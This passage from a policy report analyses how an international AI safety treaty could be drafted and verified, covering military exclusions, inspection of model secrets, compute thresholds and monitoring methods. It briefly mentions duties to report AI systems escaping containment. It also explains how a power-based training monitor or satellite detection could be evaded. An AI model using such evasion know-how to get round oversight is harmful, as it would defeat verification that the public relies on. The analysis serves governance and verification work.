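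The panel's job would be easiest under the incident and threshold clauses, where most disputes would concern facts. Even these clauses can be awkward to apply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count only the initial training or also later improvements and use. A phrase like "significantly influences" in the wide-discussion clause would give experts much less guidance. The domestic harm clause covers nearly everything, so it avoids most arguments over scope, but governments would then argue about whether the conduct was harmful.

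### Duties on states or on developers

Treaties normally bind states, not the companies that run AI laboratories. Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* describes how this limits the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In March 2026 the OPCW published a report on how AI could make it easier to design harmful chemicals, but it cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for outside review.

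A treaty body can still reach private companies. OPCW inspectors regularly visit privately owned chemical plants because the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges states to declare those plants and let the inspectors in. The convention contains no similar duty for AI models, but an AI treaty could use the same method by obliging each state to pass a law requiring its developers to report, keep records and admit inspectors. The treaty would need to state that obligation explicitly, as the incident clause does. Otherwise a government could truthfully say that it had reported everything it knew, even though no law required the company to tell it anything.

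Companies could also send incident reports to their government and the Body at the same time. This would save a day or two and make it harder for a government to withhold bad news, but the US government would probably reject it because it wants its own agencies to see the information first. A compromise would let a company contact the Body directly if its government had not passed on the report by the deadline.

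A mandate could also place duties directly on companies, through contracts or voluntary pledges such as the Paris declaration. These duties can start sooner than a treaty, but a company can withdraw from a pledge, and the laboratories that most worry other states may never sign one.

### Military and national security exclusions

Some exclusion for military AI is almost certain. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If that is right, the United States and China would probably refuse to begin negotiations on a mandate without such an exclusion.

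The wording of a ban determines how much civilian AI it also prohibits. Drafters could model a ban on the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) cites as a precedent for banning a dangerous technology early. The protocol covers lasers specifically designed to blind people. A test based on design purpose works for a weapon with one purpose but not for a general-purpose model, because the developer can truthfully say that it didn't design the model for any particular use.

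Excluding particular sites would be worse. Stauffacher warns that his own scheme assumes that AI infrastructure stays civilian and identifiable, although armed forces have drawn commercial cloud data centers into their operations. If an army rented one hall of a data center, a site exclusion could put every civilian training run in the building out of reach. An exclusion by use would lose less:

> *Illustration:* This Agreement applies to the training and testing of any AI system that the developer offers, or plans to offer, to civilians. It does not apply to the use of an AI system by armed forces or intelligence services.

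A developer could still claim during training that a model was only for military use and find civilian customers later. The threshold clause is the most vulnerable to this, because its main purpose is to catch large internal training runs. Drafters could require a full declaration and tests before the first civilian use, though the riskiest period might be over by then.

"National security" is harder to define than military use. World trade rules let a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel found in 2019 that this did not give governments unlimited discretion. The United States has always maintained that each state decides for itself, and it would probably say the same about AI. Drafters may do better to limit the exclusion's effect. A state could withhold a document on security grounds, but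 it would have to tell the Body that it had, and it would still have to warn other countries about a runaway system. A useful warning needs to describe which software the system attacks and how to block it, but not what the system was for.

### Protecting model secrets

How much an inspector has to see depends on the clause. A review of safeguards mostly requires laws, staff lists and inspection reports. To investigate an incident, the Body needs the logs relevant to the failure, and the developer can often remove unrelated material first. To test a model, the inspector must be able to run it but doesn't need a copy of its weights. Checking that a training run matched its declaration is the most intrusive, because someone has to compare the declaration with the code, the data and the resulting model.

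> *Illustration:* The Body's staff shall examine model weights, source code and training data only on premises that the developer's government has approved, and shall not copy them. Staff shall report only their conclusions.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose doing such analysis on small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure. Belfield mentions a check that reveals even less, where an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that a chip may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

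These precautions would protect a company's secrets only as well as the company itself does. In September 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organization. Security at that level should stop most criminal groups and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved their security since then, but a government that objects to inspectors on secrecy grounds should still be willing to accept a binding duty to protect model weights.

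Most findings would interest other states but would not help a thief. According to Global News, the Paris declaration's signatories plan a public repository of non-sensitive information from risk assessments, in a standard format that makes models easier to compare. The Body could publish similar information and share technical details only with states that need them to defend themselves.

### What affected states may demand

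At a minimum, an affected state should receive a warning. It should also be able to question the source state and receive reasons for a refusal. A veto over another country's laboratories would go further than the law on transboundary harm, and source states would not accept it.

> *Illustration:* Any Party may ask the Body to question another Party about a cross-border risk. The Party questioned shall answer within 14 days or explain why it will not. The Body need not name the Party that made the request.

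Anonymity would help a small country that relies on the United States or China for aid or trade and would rather not accuse either in public. It wouldn't always work, since an incident report about one country's tax office almost certainly identifies the country asking.

"Any Party" avoids a problem with the usual wording, which gives rights to states likely to suffer harm. Published weights may affect every country, but an internal training run has not yet affected any, so nobody could ask about the training run if only proven victims could ask. The Body should also warn victims that have not joined, because members' systems are likely to have the same flaw and a warning takes little effort.

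None of the five clauses provides for compensation. The hospital that lost its records would still have to sue the developer, perhaps in the source state's courts, unless governments agreed on separate compensation rules.

### Changing the list of risks

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement controlled by an executive council that starts with only the United States and China, partly because an agreement is easier to modify when few parties have to consent. Two governments can act faster than 190, but the rest of the world would have no say over which dangers the Body watched for, and the two could quietly drop a risk that had become inconvenient for both.

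A temporary addition might give the Body speed without letting its mandate drift:

> *Illustration:* Parties may add a risk to the Annex for twelve months by a two-thirds vote that includes most Parties with frontier developers. The addition then lapses unless all Parties confirm it.

If only the United States and China had frontier developers, both would have to agree to the addition, and either could end it after a year. The Body would still have had a year to collect evidence, and a government that wanted to stop the work would have to say so publicly.

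Drafters also have to decide how restrictions end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at a set of arms control and environmental treaties, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer, and found that none sets out conditions that would end the whole treaty. For a limit on training, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would specify when development could safely go further. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center. If the notice period were longer, a non-signatory might catch up while signatories were still bound.

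That reasoning applies mainly to the threshold clause if drafters turn it into a cap on training. A state loses little by staying in a review of safeguards for another year, so the notice period for the other clauses could be much longer. A long period would also stop a government from leaving as soon as it expected a bad report.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of roughly five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, in about 27 months a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁵. The range puts that tenfold drop between 17 months and nearly four years away.

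Better methods may not reduce the computing power needed at the same rate for everyone. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that most of the gains they could explain came from methods that help much more at large scale, and that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. This is mildly good news for compute thresholds, because a small group with few chips would not catch up as fast as the average rate suggests. It also means that a treaty should not permanently fix a single rate of decline.

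Open models shorten the time in which a threshold is useful. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Finke cites a 2026 estimate that American models were around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. These are averages on general tests, so the gap could be wider or narrower for a dangerous skill such as breaking into networks. If the lag is close to these estimates, a threshold that applies to a closed model gives governments perhaps half a year to prepare before a similar model is available to anyone.

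A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models, because more models pass it as companies buy more chips. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 2,000 times the draft threshold, was possible by 2030. He says the threshold should rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems. But to keep monitoring a particular danger, the Body would have to lower the threshold as methods improve. Drafters therefore have to decide whether the threshold should cover the most advanced models of the day or every model that can do a certain kind of damage.

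#### Capability tests and periodic review

Testing what a model can do measures danger more directly than counting operations does. But Scholefield and colleagues describe the field as still immature and say that small changes to a test's wording can change the result considerably. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may not be dangerous, since answering exam questions about viruses is much easier than making a virus.

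If Righetti is right, tests are better for exempting models from duties than for proving that the duties are needed. A large model that failed every well-designed capability test could return to ordinary national oversight. But the Body would need to be sure that the developer had tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, because the model would also fail if the developer made little effort. Tests also come late, since someone can steal a model as soon as it is trained.

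The simplest remedy is to review the threshold regularly, but proposals differ on how often. Scholefield and colleagues report one draft treaty in which states would meet at least once a year, and another proposal to revise thresholds every couple of months. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by about 65 percent between yearly reviews and by about 16 percent between reviews two months apart. Governments can't renegotiate a treaty six times a year, but they could let a technical committee move the threshold within fixed limits, for example to no lower than a third of its level in any year, and decide larger changes themselves.

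### What outsiders could check now

Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that declared work is what the developer says it is and confirming that nobody is doing undeclared work. They describe six largely independent methods. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Someone cheating could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

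The engineering advanced in 2026 but is still at an early stage. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that used a sensor clamped to the power supply of a single AI chip. It detected all 188 episodes of training that the experiment had hidden among permitted work. But it could miss hidden training, with no sign of a problem, if the operator had slipped some training into the recordings used as its examples of permitted work. A frontier data center has tens of thousands of chips and an owner who can study the monitor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses another obstacle, that rival states must both trust the recording device, but its design is still schematic.

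*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors with physical access to data centers can often replace verification tools that don't exist yet. Relying on inspectors makes verification possible sooner but also more intrusive, which is the tradeoff the United States is least inclined to accept.

Undeclared sites are harder to monitor. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can usually find a data center with the power of 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site a tenth as big has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. A deliberately hidden site with up to 100,000 chips might also escape notice. The estimate of 10,000 depends on a single public analysis, and intelligence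 agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

These figures make outdated thresholds a more serious problem. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 chips need about ten months to reach 10²⁶ operations. Once better methods cut the requirement to 10²⁵, 1,000 chips can finish in the same time. If the requirement halves every eight months, this tenfold cut takes a little over two years. A secret training run that once needed a building satellites can usually identify would then fit in one that is mostly beyond their ability to pick out.

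Neither the safeguards clause nor the domestic harm clause depends on new technology. Reviewers could start work under the safeguards clause almost at once, using documents, interviews and visits, as aviation auditors do. Under the domestic harm clause, auditors can check a benefits system by comparing its decisions on similar claims from different groups, if the ministry hands over the case files. The main difficulty would be finding enough auditors for every country.

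Outsiders could only partly check compliance with the incident clause. A victim's records may reveal a break-in, and a whistleblower may reveal one that a company hid, but an intrusion that neither the company nor the victim noticed would stay unknown. Outsiders could also only partly check the wide-discussion clause's duty to report escapes. That clause's containment and security duties are easier to check, because inspectors can visit a laboratory and watch specialists try to break out of a test environment or steal a dummy file.

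Under the threshold clause, inspectors could count chips at large declared sites today and compare the total with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But inspectors could not yet reliably establish what all those chips were computing without deep access to the sites, and they could not rule out a large hidden site. A government that stopped a profitable training run because of this clause would have to trust, on far from complete evidence, that its rivals would do the same.
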